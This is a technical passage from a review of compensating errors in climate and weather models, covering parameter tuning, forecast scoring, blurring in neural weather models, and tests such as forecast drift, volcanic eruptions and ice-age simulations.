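Lohmann and Ferrachat (2010), in *Impact of parametric uncertainties on the present-day climate*, found almost no such effect in the German model ECHAM5-HAM. They varied four parameters that its developers normally use to balance the radiation: the rates at which clouds form rain and snow, the unevenness of ice clouds, and the mixing of tall convective clouds with the surrounding air. They ran 169 versions of the model, including the standard one, with the aerosol emissions of 1750 and again with those of 2000. In both runs they kept the winds close to those observed in 2000, so that differences in the weather would not obscure the effect of the aerosols.

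The aerosol effect averaged −1.00 W/m² over all the versions, and −1.02 W/m² over the 15 whose radiation balance was within 1 W/m² of zero. Over all the versions it ranged from −1.12 to −0.87 W/m², a spread of 25%. Among the balanced versions the spread was 11%, or about a tenth of a W/m², compared with up to 1.2 W/m² in CM3.

The rain formulas probably explain much of the contrast. In ECHAM5-HAM, the tuning parameter multiplies the rate at which rain forms. Doubling it doubles the rate in clean and polluted clouds alike, so unlike the threshold in CM3, it does not directly change how strongly pollution slows the rain. Faster rain slightly reduced the aerosol effect in ECHAM5-HAM too, because it left less water in the clouds.

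Lohmann and Ferrachat also describe a comparison in which several models used the same aerosol concentrations and the same formulas for droplets and rain. The models then differed by only 0.1 W/m² in the effect of aerosols on cloud brightness. When they shared only aerosol emissions and used their own cloud formulas, they differed by 1.1 W/m² in the total indirect effect. The form of the equations can thus matter more than the values modellers choose during final tuning.

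Lohmann and Ferrachat limit their conclusion to one model and four parameters. They did not vary shallow convection or the processes that create and remove aerosols. An earlier study of a previous version of the model found that combinations of parameters could change the aerosol effect by more than 1 W/m². Still, their result shows that balancing a model's radiation need not alter its aerosol forcing. This varies between models, so each centre has to check its own.

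### Tuning the sensitivity openly

Mauritsen and Roeckner matched past warming by lowering their model's sensitivity rather than adding aerosol cooling. The intermediate version of the model, with a sensitivity of about 7 K, was bound to warm too much, since its predecessor had already done so with 3.5 K. Correcting programming errors had raised the sensitivity, and the team didn't want to restore those errors. It also had no plans at the time to add more aerosol cooling, so it decided to lower the sensitivity to about 3 K and disclose that it had done so.

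The team based the target on its experience in 2014 rather than on a careful calculation. For a while it considered accepting any sensitivity up to 4 K, and it would probably have rejected a value below 2 K. The finished model had a sensitivity of about 2.8 K. In 100 runs of one version and ten of another, its average warming followed the observations very closely.

The team could have kept the sensitivity at 7 K and added stronger aerosol cooling instead. Mauritsen and Roeckner explored this with a simple model with one layer for the surface and upper ocean and another for the deep ocean. When set to imitate their finished climate model, it reproduced past warming well. Raising its sensitivity to 7 K made it warm by about 0.5 K too much. Strengthening the peak aerosol cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 W/m² brought the total warming back to roughly the observed amount.

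However, the timing of the warming was wrong, and the simulated planet was colder than the real one from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and changed little afterwards, while the forcing from greenhouse gases kept rising. A highly sensitive model with strong aerosol cooling therefore warms too little in the mid-20th century and too fast afterwards.

This gives modellers a test that the total warming cannot provide. The current energy imbalance would not have distinguished the two runs. For 2011, it was 0.76 W/m² in the standard run and 0.80 in the high-sensitivity run, both within the uncertainty of the observed value of 0.71. The timing test is not conclusive, however. Mauritsen and Roeckner point out that the geographical pattern of ocean warming can temporarily increase the heat that escapes to space. A strong enough effect could reduce past warming without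 changing its timing or the model's eventual sensitivity.

Lowering a model's sensitivity can itself introduce compensating errors. The team set no limits on the responses of individual cloud types, so two responses could be wrong in opposite directions and the model's sensitivity could still be about 3 K. Mauritsen and Roeckner acknowledge that the individual responses may differ from independent estimates.

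Other centres may have avoided high sensitivities without reporting it. Climate sensitivity is inversely proportional to the feedback parameter λ, the extra heat lost for each degree of warming. If λ varies symmetrically around an average across models, its low values produce a long tail of very high sensitivities. CMIP3 and CMIP5 contain fewer high-sensitivity models than this spread would produce. Mauritsen and Roeckner suggest that centres may have discarded some, as their own did, but they call this speculation and note that there may have been too few models to fill the tail.

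### Whether past warming is a fair target

Modelling centres disagree about whether tuning a model to match past warming is legitimate. In the 2014 survey by Hourdin and colleagues, 35% of centres rated twentieth-century warming as a very important or decisive target, while 30% would not consider it at all during development. About a fifth of the centres adjusted parameters using simulations of the twentieth century. GFDL, which had not tuned CM3 this way, later considered the temperature record when tuning both the aerosol forcing and sensitivity of a new model.

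Those who oppose tuning models to past warming want to keep the temperature record as an independent test. They would develop a model from physical theory and observations of the present climate, and only then compare its past warming with the record. Modellers who adjust a model until its past warming is right lose that test. They may also match the record by combining too high a sensitivity with too much aerosol cooling, and so overestimate future warming.

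Those who accept tuning to the warming record point out that it contains information about how the climate responds to forcing, which models have to predict. The average climate of recent decades constrains that response only weakly, as with CM3. Knutti asked why modellers should ignore the warming trend when they already use so many other observations. Mauritsen and Roeckner regard matching past warming as a necessary but not sufficient test, and they see good reason for a centre to adjust a model that is certain to fail it before spending months on simulations.

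Keeping the record independent is also hard, because a team can respond to the warming without adjusting a parameter to match it. It may stop changing a sensitive parameter once the match looks good, replace a formula it suspects makes the sensitivity too high, or leave out an uncertain aerosol effect. The developers of the earlier German model avoided changing parameters that they thought would alter its cloud response to warming. Hourdin and colleagues doubt that even a model's developers can be sure such knowledge did not influence their choices.

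Openly tuning a model to past warming seems preferable to claiming an independence that nobody can check, because readers then know not to count the match as a separate success. But the total warming is one number, so it cannot determine both the sensitivity and the aerosol forcing. Modellers who tune to it need separate evidence about at least one of them, such as the timing of the warming or satellite measurements of rain. They should also not try to match the total more closely than about 0.1 K, because natural variability alone can change a century's warming by that much.

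Hourdin and colleagues suggest building model versions with unusually high or low sensitivity and adjusting their aerosol forcing so that they still reproduce twentieth-century warming. Researchers could then test these versions against other evidence, such as the climates of the distant past, to find out which combinations of sensitivity and aerosol forcing fail.

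## Why a better component can make a weather forecast worse

Weather centres run into compensating errors whenever they try to improve a model. They accept a change only if forecasts stay as accurate or improve, so they may reject a real correction because the error it removes was offsetting another one.

### How centres score a forecast

To score a forecast, a centre compares it with an analysis, an estimate of the actual state of the atmosphere that combines observations with a short earlier forecast. One headline quantity is the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa, roughly 5.5 km up. A map of this height shows the large highs and lows that steer the weather. The most common score is the root-mean-square error:

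RMSE = √[average of (forecast − analysis)²]

A lower value of this score means a better forecast. Another score, the anomaly correlation, measures how well the forecast's departures from the usual weather match those in the analysis. It is 1 for a perfect forecast, and researchers often count a forecast as skilful until the correlation drops to 0.6. Centres also check the temperature two metres above the ground, which matters to most users.

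To test a change, developers run the old and new versions from the same starting conditions for many past days and compare their forecast scores. They can tune a parameter the same way, keeping the value that scores best.

Suppose a model's night-time temperatures contain two systematic errors. Its formula for turbulent mixing makes the air 1.5 K too warm, and its formula for heat exchange with the ground makes it 2.0 K too cold. The weather adds a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 K. The RMSE is then √((mean error)² + 1.5²).

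| Version | Error from mixing | Error from heat exchange | Mean error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1.5 K | −2.0 K | −0.5 K | 1.6 K |
| Better mixing | +0.5 K | −2.0 K | −1.5 K | 2.1 K |
| Perfect mixing | 0 | −2.0 K | −2.0 K | 2.5 K |
| Better mixing and heat exchange | +0.5 K | −0.5 K | 0 | 1.5 K |

The model with perfect mixing has the worst score. If developers change nothing but the mixing, they can improve the score only by increasing the mixing error to between 1.5 and 2.5 K, so every real improvement fails the test. The last version scores best, although it still has two smaller errors that cancel each other.

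### Too much mixing on still nights

The European Centre's forecasting model, the IFS, had a problem of this kind for about twenty years. On a clear night the ground loses heat, and the air just above it becomes colder and denser than the air higher up. Such air is stable, meaning that it resists vertical motion, so turbulence weakens. The IFS calculates the strength of the mixing as

K = l² × S × f(Ri)

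where l is a mixing length, S is the rate at which the wind changes with height, and f is a function that shrinks as the air becomes more stable. Developers can adjust f and the upper limit of l. The IFS used a limit of 150 m, compared with 40 m at the UK's Met Office and 30 m at NCEP, while one set of measurements suggested 23 m. Because l is squared, lowering the limit from 150 to 30 m can by itself weaken the mixing up to 25 times well above the ground.

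In the 1990s, the Centre's scientists found two benefits to mixing the model's air more than measurements justified. The extra mixing spread the night's heat loss through a deeper layer, which warmed nights that had been too cold. It also increased drag near the ground, which weakened overactive storms.

Sandu, Beljaars and colleagues (2013), in *Why is it so difficult to represent stably stratified conditions*, tested whether the model still needed the extra mixing. They ran ten-day forecasts from each day of January 2011 and July 2010, using a control version and versions with less mixing. Less mixing improved the forecast winds near the ground. At a measuring tower in Cabauw in the Netherlands, the error in night-time wind speed at 200 m fell by more than half in January and nearly vanished in July. But forecast winter nights over land, most of which were already too cold, became colder.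 The 500 hPa scores for the northern winter also got significantly worse, although the January scores for the Southern Hemisphere improved.

The team then looked for the errors that the mixing had been offsetting. Increasing the drag from small-scale hills by 50% recovered part of the lost skill in the northern winter. Doubling a parameter that controls how easily heat flows between the surface and the soil or snow beneath it warmed the nights by 0.2 to 2 °C. There are few measurements of these processes, so either change could have been offsetting yet another error. The heat-flow change had some independent support, because it nearly halved the daytime errors in soil temperature at German stations in spring and summer.

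In *Improving the representation of stable boundary layers*, Sandu reports that the Centre's November 2013 update reduced the mixing, increased the drag over mountains and strengthened the heat exchange in forested areas. In six months of test forecasts, the large-scale errors in the northern winter fell significantly only when the mixing and the drag changed together. Night temperatures changed little, improving in some areas and getting slightly worse in others. The error in wind direction near the ground, which had been 10 to 15° on European nights for two decades, fell by 3° in winter and 1° in summer. Sandu calls the solution "not entirely satisfactory", but it removed part of an error that developers had been unable to reduce by changing the mixing alone.

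### Slower improvement and what centres do about it

Hourdin and colleagues argue that the more strongly a model has been tuned, the harder it is to show that a better formula helps. Developers chose the other settings to suit the old formula, so tuning can keep new ideas out of a model. Philosophers of science discuss this problem as entrenchment, and forecasting centres have known about it for decades. The Met Office had the same difficulty with stable air. Edwards, McGregor and colleagues report in *Assessment of Numerical Weather Forecasts Against Near-Surface Observations Over an Annual Cycle* that more physically realistic mixing formulas made the model's surface too cold, which was unacceptable because temperature is such an important forecast product.

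Retuning the model after each change makes the comparison fairer, but it takes time and may only move the compensation somewhere else. Testing changes in packages, as the European Centre did, works if developers can guess which errors offset each other. They can't test every combination, because just ten optional changes make 1,024 of them. Helpful changes in a package can also mask a harmful one, so developers still need to test each change separately.

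Hourdin and colleagues recommend not giving performance scores too much weight compared with measures of individual processes. A recent Nordic case supports this advice. *Impact of Adjustments in Surface–Atmosphere Coupling for Model Forecasts in Stable Conditions* (Kähnert, Sodemann and colleagues, 2025) compares two operational models, one of which lets stable air weaken the exchange of heat with the surface. That model's surface had become cut off from the air above, much as in runaway cooling, a known fault in which weak mixing lets the ground get colder and colder. Yet the model had smaller temperature errors at Sodankylä in northern Finland, which made the setting seem justified.

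Measuring individual physical processes can reveal such a fault. Day (2020), in *Measuring the Impact of a New Snow Model*, examined how surface temperature and heat flows respond to incoming radiation, to check that temperature forecasts had improved for the right reasons. Examining the first hours of a forecast can also help. But a centre that adopts a more realistic formula despite worse scores still gives its users worse forecasts until it finds the other error.

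### Why learned models blur the weather

Since 2023, neural networks that learn from past weather have matched or beaten physical models on many standard scores. Most are trained on ERA5, the European Centre's reconstruction of past weather, or reanalysis, which combines observations with a physical model. Networks such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather take the current state of the atmosphere and predict the state a few hours to a day later, and each prediction can be fed back in to extend the forecast. During training, an algorithm adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, to reduce the average error, often the mean squared error, so developers are in effect tuning the whole model to a forecast score.

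Suppose a network correctly predicts a storm but puts it in the wrong place. The squared error counts this twice, once where the storm is missing and once where it wrongly appears. A forecast without any storm has only the first error. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, and Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, show why it leads to blurring. If the real weather varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1, the forecast varies with a standard deviation of σ, and the two have a correlation of ρ, the expected squared error is

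MSE = σ² + 1 − 2ρσ

The mean squared error is lowest when σ, the forecast's variation relative to the observed variation, equals ρ, the correlation between forecast and observations. With a correlation of 0.6, a forecast with realistic variation has an error of 0.80, and one with 60% of that variation has an error of 0.64. When the correlation is below 0.5, even a flat forecast has a lower error than a realistic one.

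Small features are affected most because they are hardest to place correctly. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) calculates that a 50 km displacement is penalized over a thousand times as heavily for a weather pattern with a wavelength of 200 km as for an equally strong one of 8,000 km. Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, measured the scale below which a model loses more than half of the real wind energy. For GraphCast, that scale grew from 320 km after 12 hours to about 1,130 km after ten days, while for the physics-based IFS it stayed at about 110 km.

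Blurring does reduce the squared error, so it is not a compensating error. It is closer to a Goodhart effect, because it improves the score but users also want to know how strong a storm will be. The same preference for weaker storms can affect how centres judge physical models, because a storm in the wrong place adds less squared error if it is weak. But this probably doesn't explain the whole result for stable air, because the anomaly correlation also got worse, and it is much less sensitive to the strength of the pattern.

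### Sharper forecasts

By 2026, developers had several ways to reduce blurring. Subich and colleagues split the squared error at each spatial scale into one part for wrong strength and another for poor correlation, then changed the second part so that weakening the pattern no longer reduces it. Retraining GraphCast with this measure took about 26 days of computing on a single graphics processor. The finest scale it represented realistically improved from 1,250 to 160 km, and it predicted the strength of tropical cyclones better. *FastNet* (2025) reports that a loss function of this kind made another model sharper but raised its RMSE by a few percent. A centre that compared the two versions only by RMSE would have kept the blurrier one.

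Other models, such as GenCast and AIFS-CRPS, use random noise to produce many possible forecasts, each of which can contain a sharp storm in a different place. NeuralGCM combines physical equations for the large-scale flow with learned formulas for smaller processes. In the tests by Kasteleyn and colleagues, its forecasts kept their fine detail for ten days, though training it takes about six times the resources needed to train GraphCast.

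Realism and accuracy can conflict even without blurring. In a physical model, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow quickly at small scales and then spread to larger ones, which is the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that learned models lack this effect, even some that blur little. They compared four versions of Pangu-Weather that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. With one-hour steps, the growth of small differences was much closer to that in a physical model, but forecasts remained skilful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. They argue that coarse training data let a network learn the average effect of small, fast processes without their rapid error growth. The hourly version also feeds its output back 24 times as often as the 24-hour version, so accumulated errors may explain part of the lost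 skill. In experiments with a simple system of equations, networks with the same design forecast worse when their training data included the small scales, which supports the argument about coarse data.

### Whether errors can cancel inside a network

A learned model has no separate cloud or mixing formula, but its errors can still offset errors in the starting conditions. For 36 past dates, Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, searched for corrections that would bring GraphCast's ten-day forecasts close to the actual weather. Correcting only the starting conditions reduced the training error by 79%, correcting only the model's weights by 76%, and correcting both by 80%. The match with the actual weather therefore could not show whether the starting conditions or the weights had been wrong.

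Starting conditions that cut GraphCast's 500 hPa error by 79% cut Pangu-Weather's by only 14%, which suggests that much of the correction was specific to GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim then accepted changes to the starting conditions only if they helped both models, and adjusted GraphCast's weights to reduce the remaining error. The new starting conditions reduced the error by 31% in GraphCast and 21% in Pangu-Weather. Together with the new weights, they reduced GraphCast's error by 75%. But the new weights alone improved the first day's forecast by 7% and made the fifth day's 9% worse. Like the IFS's old mixing, the weights worked well only with the settings they had been fitted to. Part of this may be overfitting, because Vonich and Hakim fitted each correction to a single ten-day period whose outcome they already knew.

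Errors in different quantities can also cancel. Kasteleyn and colleagues found that GraphCast loses dry air and gains water vapour during a forecast, while the total energy of its atmosphere drifts very little. They do not call this compensation, but losing air removes energy and gaining vapour adds it, so the two errors partly cancel in the total. In a physical model, developers could look for the faulty formula and replace it. Nobody can yet do this reliably in a neural network, where a single weight has no physical meaning and may affect every variable.

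Networks can also learn errors from their training data. *Building Machine Learning Limited Area Models* (2025) found that regional networks in Switzerland and Denmark had nearly the same biases as the physical models whose output they were trained on. But networks don't learn every error. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) tested whether GraphCast had learned to predict overly warm mornings in Ethiopia because of a fault in ERA5. It found a warm bias of only 0.14 K, similar to the biases in other regions.

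The same problem arises when developers put a learned component into a physical model. A component trained separately can lose skill or make the model unstable once the two interact, according to *Approximate Adjoint Models for Memory and Compute-Efficient Online Learning of Hybrid Models* (2026). *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) concludes that learned formulas help if developers recalibrate them together with the existing ones. Training the component inside the full model fits it to the rest of the model, but if the only target is the full model's output, the component may also learn to offset errors in the other formulas.

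## How to detect errors that cancel

Two errors that cancel in one quantity seldom cancel in every other quantity or under all conditions, so modellers can find them by checking other quantities or conditions. The tests below are ordered roughly by how much computing they need. The first uses only output that a modelling centre has already stored, and the last ones simulate another climate for centuries of model time.

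### Splitting the total

If the errors in the parts of a total are e₁ to eₙ, the amount that cancels out of sight is

hidden error = Σ|eᵢ| − |Σeᵢ|

Modellers can split a total by region, season or type of cloud, or into sunlight and heat, as long as they have observations of each part. To measure how much the errors cancel, they can add up the sizes of the errors in the parts and subtract the size of the net error. The result is zero when all the errors have the same sign. In a hypothetical forecast with night-time errors of +1.5 K and −2.0 K, it is 3.5 − 0.5 = 3.0 K, six times the net error that a user would notice.

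Splitting Earth's energy imbalance into its components can add information that the total doesn't give. In *Earth's Energy Imbalance More Than Doubled in Recent Decades* (2025), Mauritsen, Tsushima and colleagues report that the imbalance reached 1.8 W/m² in 2023, about twice what climate models had predicted. Forster and Rosen, in *Earth's energy imbalance has doubled*, also describe it as at record levels. The rise seems to come mainly from the planet reflecting less sunlight.

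A warming planet emits more heat, which reduces its energy imbalance. As snow and ice retreat and, in many models, clouds change, it also absorbs more sunlight, which increases the imbalance. The net trend is the rise in absorbed sunlight minus the rise in emitted heat. A model in which absorbed sunlight rises by 0.3 W/m² per decade and emitted heat stays constant has the same net trend as one in which absorbed sunlight rises by 0.8 and emitted heat by 0.5.

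Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, separated the trends in sunlight and heat in the CMIP6 models for 2001 to 2023. The net trend had no clear relationship with climate sensitivity, but all the models with a sensitivity below 2.5 K had weak trends in both sunlight and heat, while satellites measured strong ones. By their estimate, models with a sensitivity of 2.93 K or less fall outside the observed range. Falling aerosol pollution also lets in more sunlight, but a sensitivity of 2.5 K would fit the satellite data only if the models underestimated this effect by at least half. The test constrains high sensitivities much less, because the trends of models above 4 K are widely scattered.

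The models do better on some other measures. Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026) examined 239 runs of 30 CMIP6 models in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude*. They first subtracted each model's energy imbalance in its pre-industrial control run, since many models leak energy. Every observed yearly value, including the 2023 record, then lay within the range of the runs. Myhre and colleagues had found that the 2023 value was above all the models, but they used only one run of each. The average imbalance from 2001 to 2025 agreed with the observations in 13 models, was too low in 15 and was too high in 2.

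The trend was harder to match than the average. Only 10 of the 30 models agreed with the satellites for 2001 to 2025, and 22 disagreed with a longer record going back to 1985. The average looks better partly because the models' imbalance is too large at the start of the period and too small at the end, so the errors cancel over time. The average is also weaker evidence than the trend because several centres tune their models towards a particular present-day imbalance.

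A model can match the observed trend and still have errors. The KACE-1-0-G model comes very close to the observed trend, but its energy imbalance rises only weakly before 2014 and after 2015. It jumps between those years, when the runs switch from historical inputs to a future scenario. The model may leave out volcanic particles after the switch.

Researchers have not settled why most models underestimate the trend. Mauritsen and colleagues list the pattern of ocean warming and the treatment of aerosols among the possible causes. Bimpiri and colleagues cannot tell whether the cause is faulty forcing or feedbacks, or natural variability, but they think variability or wrongly applied forcing is more likely than too low a sensitivity. The average imbalance in their study best fits models with a sensitivity of 3 to 5 K. Like the results of Myhre and colleagues, this is evidence against the lowest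 sensitivities.

Splitting a total into parts can still miss errors that cancel, because each part may itself be a sum. For example, a model could match the observed trend in absorbed sunlight by combining too strong a change in clouds with too weak a change in aerosols.

### Checking single processes

Modellers can go further and compare a single process in the model with observations of that process. The satellite test of CM3 did this and showed that rain started too early in the version that best matched past warming. Such a test takes more work than splitting a total, because modellers often have to rerun the model with a satellite simulator and save more output.

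Comparing models with observations separately for different cloud conditions can reveal a response that has the wrong sign. According to Michibata and colleagues, added aerosols tend to increase the water in low clouds when the air is stable. In unstable air, and in clouds that are not raining, they can reduce it, because smaller droplets evaporate faster when dry air mixes in. Global models almost always simulate an increase, since most of them represent only the way aerosols delay rainfall. This error is visible without averaging, and it suggests that the models lack the faster evaporation.

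A process test does not show how much a fault affects the global result, and it covers only what instruments can measure under present conditions. Inferring a response from everyday observations is also hard. For example, polluted air often differs from clean air in humidity and wind, so a difference between polluted and clean clouds may be due to the weather rather than the pollution.

### The first hours of a forecast

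Researchers at the European Centre (ECMWF) developed a test that looks for errors before they have had time to interact. Rodwell and Palmer (2007), in *Using NWP to assess climate models*, where NWP stands for numerical weather prediction, start forecasts from an analysis every six hours for a month. They then average how the model's temperature, humidity and winds drift during roughly the first six hours. For temperature, the drift is a sum of contributions:

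drift = air motion + radiation + convection + large-scale rain + other processes

Over the Amazon, for instance, condensation in convective clouds warms the air, while rising motion and radiation cool it. In a perfect model, these large terms would almost balance when averaged over 124 forecasts. If the model's convection is too weak, the air cools at the start of each forecast, and observations have to correct the cooling every time.

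Errors could also cancel at the start of a forecast, but Rodwell and Palmer consider complete cancellation very unlikely because it would have to happen at every location and height, and different processes dominate in different places. The observations also keep the starting state close to the real one. ECMWF's *The benefits of a seamless approach to prediction* describes the first timestep as giving a "local" evaluation of the fast processes. Later in a forecast, each process responds to the errors of the others.

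Rodwell and Palmer tried the test on a suspicious parameter. An earlier project had run 2,017 versions of a climate model on volunteers' home computers. Some had a climate sensitivity of about 11 K, and a comparison with the present climate could not rule them out. In the most sensitive versions, rising convective clouds mixed with the surrounding air at only a fifth of the usual rate. Rodwell and Palmer made a similar change to the European Centre's model:

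| | Standard model | Mixing cut to a fifth | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial temperature drift, global average | 0.38 K per day | 0.61 K per day | |
| Combined drift score (lower is better) | 0.90 | 1.27 | |
| Amazon rainfall on day 5 | 5.8 mm per day | 6.1 mm per day | 7.1 mm per day |
| Amazon cloud cover on day 5 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The altered model was clearly worse in the first hours. By day five, its rain and cloud over the Amazon looked about as good as the standard model's, because other processes had adjusted to the faulty convection. It also passed a conventional test against the present climate. This shows that simulating the present climate well is weak evidence that this parameter is right. It does not rule out a sensitivity of 11 K in the original project, which used a different model.

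The month of forecasts took as much computing as 4.7 years of coupled simulation, less than 5% of what is needed to test the present climate, which takes a century or more of simulation. Almost all of that computing went into producing the analyses, which requires a system that feeds observations into the centre's own model. Centres without such a system can start from another centre's analysis, but their model then spends the first hours adjusting to a state that a different model produced, so they usually look at the days after that.

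Ma, Xie and colleagues (2014), in *On the Correspondence between Mean Forecast Errors and Climate Errors*, compared five-day forecasts for July and August 2009 with 30 simulated summers in five atmosphere models. A closely related comparison of six models, *On the correspondence between short- and long-timescale systematic errors*, found that most errors in the long simulations, especially those involving moisture, also appeared in the forecasts. A modeller who finds an error in a forecast can study it before the slower parts of the climate respond.

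Neither version of the test can assess slow processes, such as the mixing of heat into the deep ocean, or confirm a model's climate sensitivity. The Met Office applied the first-hours test to HadGEM3, whose sensitivity had risen from 3.2 to 5.5 K between versions. Changes to aerosols and to clouds containing both liquid and ice explained much of the rise. When the Met Office removed both changes, the drift score worsened slightly, from 0.97 to 1.03. The changes therefore seem to be real improvements, but the sensitivity could still be wrong because of a process they did not affect.

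### A volcanic eruption as an experiment

Modellers usually tune a model's average state to match observations, so they learn more about cancelling errors by testing the model's response to a disturbance they did not use for tuning. The main difficulty is knowing what would have happened without the disturbance.

In 2014 the Holuhraun eruption in Iceland released sulphur dioxide that spread a haze of fine particles over the North Atlantic for months. Researchers used machine learning to estimate, from the weather, how the clouds would have looked without the eruption. The difference between this estimate and the satellite observations gives the effect of the particles. Wang, Neubauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in global climate models to represent cloud response to aerosols*, compared this earlier result with the effect in six models. They ran each model for October 2014 with and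 without the volcanic emissions, keeping the winds close to the real ones. The runs took little computing because each model needed only a year to settle before that October, but suitable eruptions are rare.

Wang and colleagues measured how much each cloud property changes when the number of droplets rises by 1%. The optical depth τ of a cloud is roughly proportional to the water L above each square metre of ground, divided by the droplet radius r. For small percentage changes,

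change in τ = change in L − change in r

Smaller droplets and more water therefore both make a cloud block more light. In the observed medians, droplets shrink by 0.37% and water increases by 0.02%, which together raise optical depth by 0.39%.

| Change for 1% more droplets | Observed median | 90% range | Six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking of droplets | 0.37% | 0.16 to 0.92% | 0.15 to 0.32% |
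| Increase in cloud water | 0.02% | −0.18 to 0.21% | Five above the median, two of them far above the range |
| Increase in optical depth | 0.39% | 0.11 to 0.96% | All within the middle half of the observed distribution |
| Increase in cloud cover | 0.42% | 0.09 to 1.06% | Five below the range, one at its lower edge |

All six models simulated the optical depth well, but in five of them the droplets shrank too little and the clouds gained too much water. Checking optical depth alone would have missed these errors. Only the French model CNRM-ESM2-1 came close to the observations on both droplet size and cloud water.

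The evidence for cancellation is stronger in some models than in others, because the observed ranges are wide. Two models, both based on the German ECHAM6, gained far more water than the observed range. The other three show the offset when compared with the medians, but their individual responses lie within the ranges or at their edge.

Part of the offset may follow from geometry. In a cloud of fixed depth, the amount of water L is proportional to N × r³, where N is the number of droplets and r is their radius. If the water increases by x% for every 1% more droplets, the radius shrinks by (1 − x) / 3%. With x = 0, this gives 0.33%, close to the observed median. With x = 0.3, it gives only 0.23%, because the same droplets hold more water. So a third of the effect of excess water on optical depth would cancel automatically. Geometry cannot explain the whole offset, because the 0.15% shrinkage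 in the British model UKESM1 would require x = 0.55, but its water response is within the observed range.

The errors in cloud cover did not cancel. Five of the six models calculate cover from relative humidity alone, as Sundqvist's formula does. In these models, extra particles can change the cover only by changing how much moisture stays in the air. The sixth, CESM2, also uses the amount of cloud water, but its cloud cover still responded too weakly.

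Wang and colleagues tried to repair this in one of the ECHAM6 models. They tested five combinations of cloud formulas, including one that tracks cloud cover from one time step to the next, and none reproduced the observed increase. They then changed individual parameters in two of the combinations to try to strengthen the response. In the default version, they slowed the formation of rain, doubled its evaporation and lowered the humidity at which clouds form over the ocean, among other changes. Cloud cover responded slightly more but remained outside the range. Most of these changes also increased the excess cloud water, so the model began to overestimate the response of optical depth. Ten repeat runs of each of five versions differed by far less than the gap between model and observations, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

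This is good evidence of a structural error, at least in that model. It comes from only one month and one region, although the eruption affected a mix of cloud types similar to the global mix, and two of the models responded to worldwide human pollution much as they did to the volcano. Satellite retrievals of cloud properties also have errors, and different weather could change the effect of the same emissions on radiation by up to 30%. A model with correct cloud responses could still produce the wrong amount of cooling. CESM2 and CNRM-ESM2-1 respond similarly to added droplets, but aerosols acting through clouds cool the planet about three times as much in CESM2.

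### The last ice age

The most demanding test is to simulate a different climate, and CESM2 is also an example here. The model, developed at NCAR, reproduces twentieth-century warming well and has a climate sensitivity above 5 K. It could match the observed warming because its sensitivity is realistic or because aerosol cooling offsets a sensitivity that is too high.

The Last Glacial Maximum, about 21,000 years ago, can help separate the two explanations. Greenhouse gas concentrations were much lower and ice sheets covered large parts of the northern continents, but there was no industrial pollution to mask an excessive response. In *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model*, Zhu and colleagues (2021) found that CESM2 simulated a glacial climate more than 11 °C colder than the pre-industrial one. Estimates from proxies, which are physical and chemical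 traces of past temperatures, put the cooling at about 4.4 to 6.8 °C. The previous version of the model simulated much less cooling than CESM2. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the sensitivity of CESM2, and probably its projected warming, is too high.

The size of the discrepancy makes this convincing, but part of an excess could come from the response to ice sheets rather than to carbon dioxide, because ice sheets concentrate the cooling at higher latitudes, where the climate responds more strongly. The height of the ice sheets and the amount of dust in the air are also uncertain. The test is slow because each version of the model needs at least a century of simulated time in both climates before the difference is clear, and several centuries before it settles.

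### Finding the fault behind a failed test

A simulation depends on hundreds of formulas, parameter values and inputs. If it fails a test, at least one of them is probably wrong, but the result alone seldom shows which. The simulated ice-age cooling, for example, is a single number that many different changes could reduce.

NCAR scientists and their colleagues looked for the cause by replacing parts of CESM2's cloud formulas with older versions, one at a time. On a coarser grid, the standard model was 9.0 °C colder in the ice age after 100 simulated years. Restoring the old formula for ice formation reduced the cooling to 5.9 °C, and restoring those for droplet and crystal growth reduced it to 6.3 °C. Either replacement would have passed the test. But the newer formulas had a better physical basis, so restoring the old ones might only have brought back a compensating error.

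The team then found that the model capped the number of ice crystals in a cloud. Developers had not updated this cap when they introduced the new ice formula. Removing the cap reduced the cooling to 6.8 °C, but in some places the clouds then contained about ten times too many crystals. Calculating the cloud processes every 75 seconds instead of every 600 largely solved that problem and reduced the cooling further, to 6.4 °C.

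The revised model has a climate sensitivity of about 4 K, and aerosols acting through clouds cool it by 1.3 W/m² instead of 1.7. Both versions reproduce the warming since 1850, so the team could not have used the historical record to choose between them.

Errors can also come from a model's inputs. In CESM2, the energy imbalance drops suddenly in 2015, apparently because the scenario adds an average amount of volcanic particles even though no major eruption followed. Bimpiri and colleagues estimate that without the drop, the imbalance would have grown by about 0.34 W/m² per decade between 1995 and 2035, twice as fast as in the model. Changing the cloud formulas to correct that trend would have introduced a new compensating error.

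The closer a test is to a single process, the more it narrows the search for errors. Modellers can compare a map of the model's unwanted drift in the first hours of a forecast with maps of each process's contribution. In 1992, researchers did this for winds and found a problem in the European Centre's formula for the drag from atmospheric waves. Temperature errors have been harder to trace, perhaps because several of them overlap.

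### When a test starts to guide tuning

The team that revised CESM2 used the ice age to choose between versions, so the new model's realistic simulation of the ice age is not independent evidence that its clouds are right. Realistic simulations of the warm climates of about 3 and 50 million years ago, which the standard CESM2 makes too hot, would be stronger evidence, provided that nobody used those climates to select the model.

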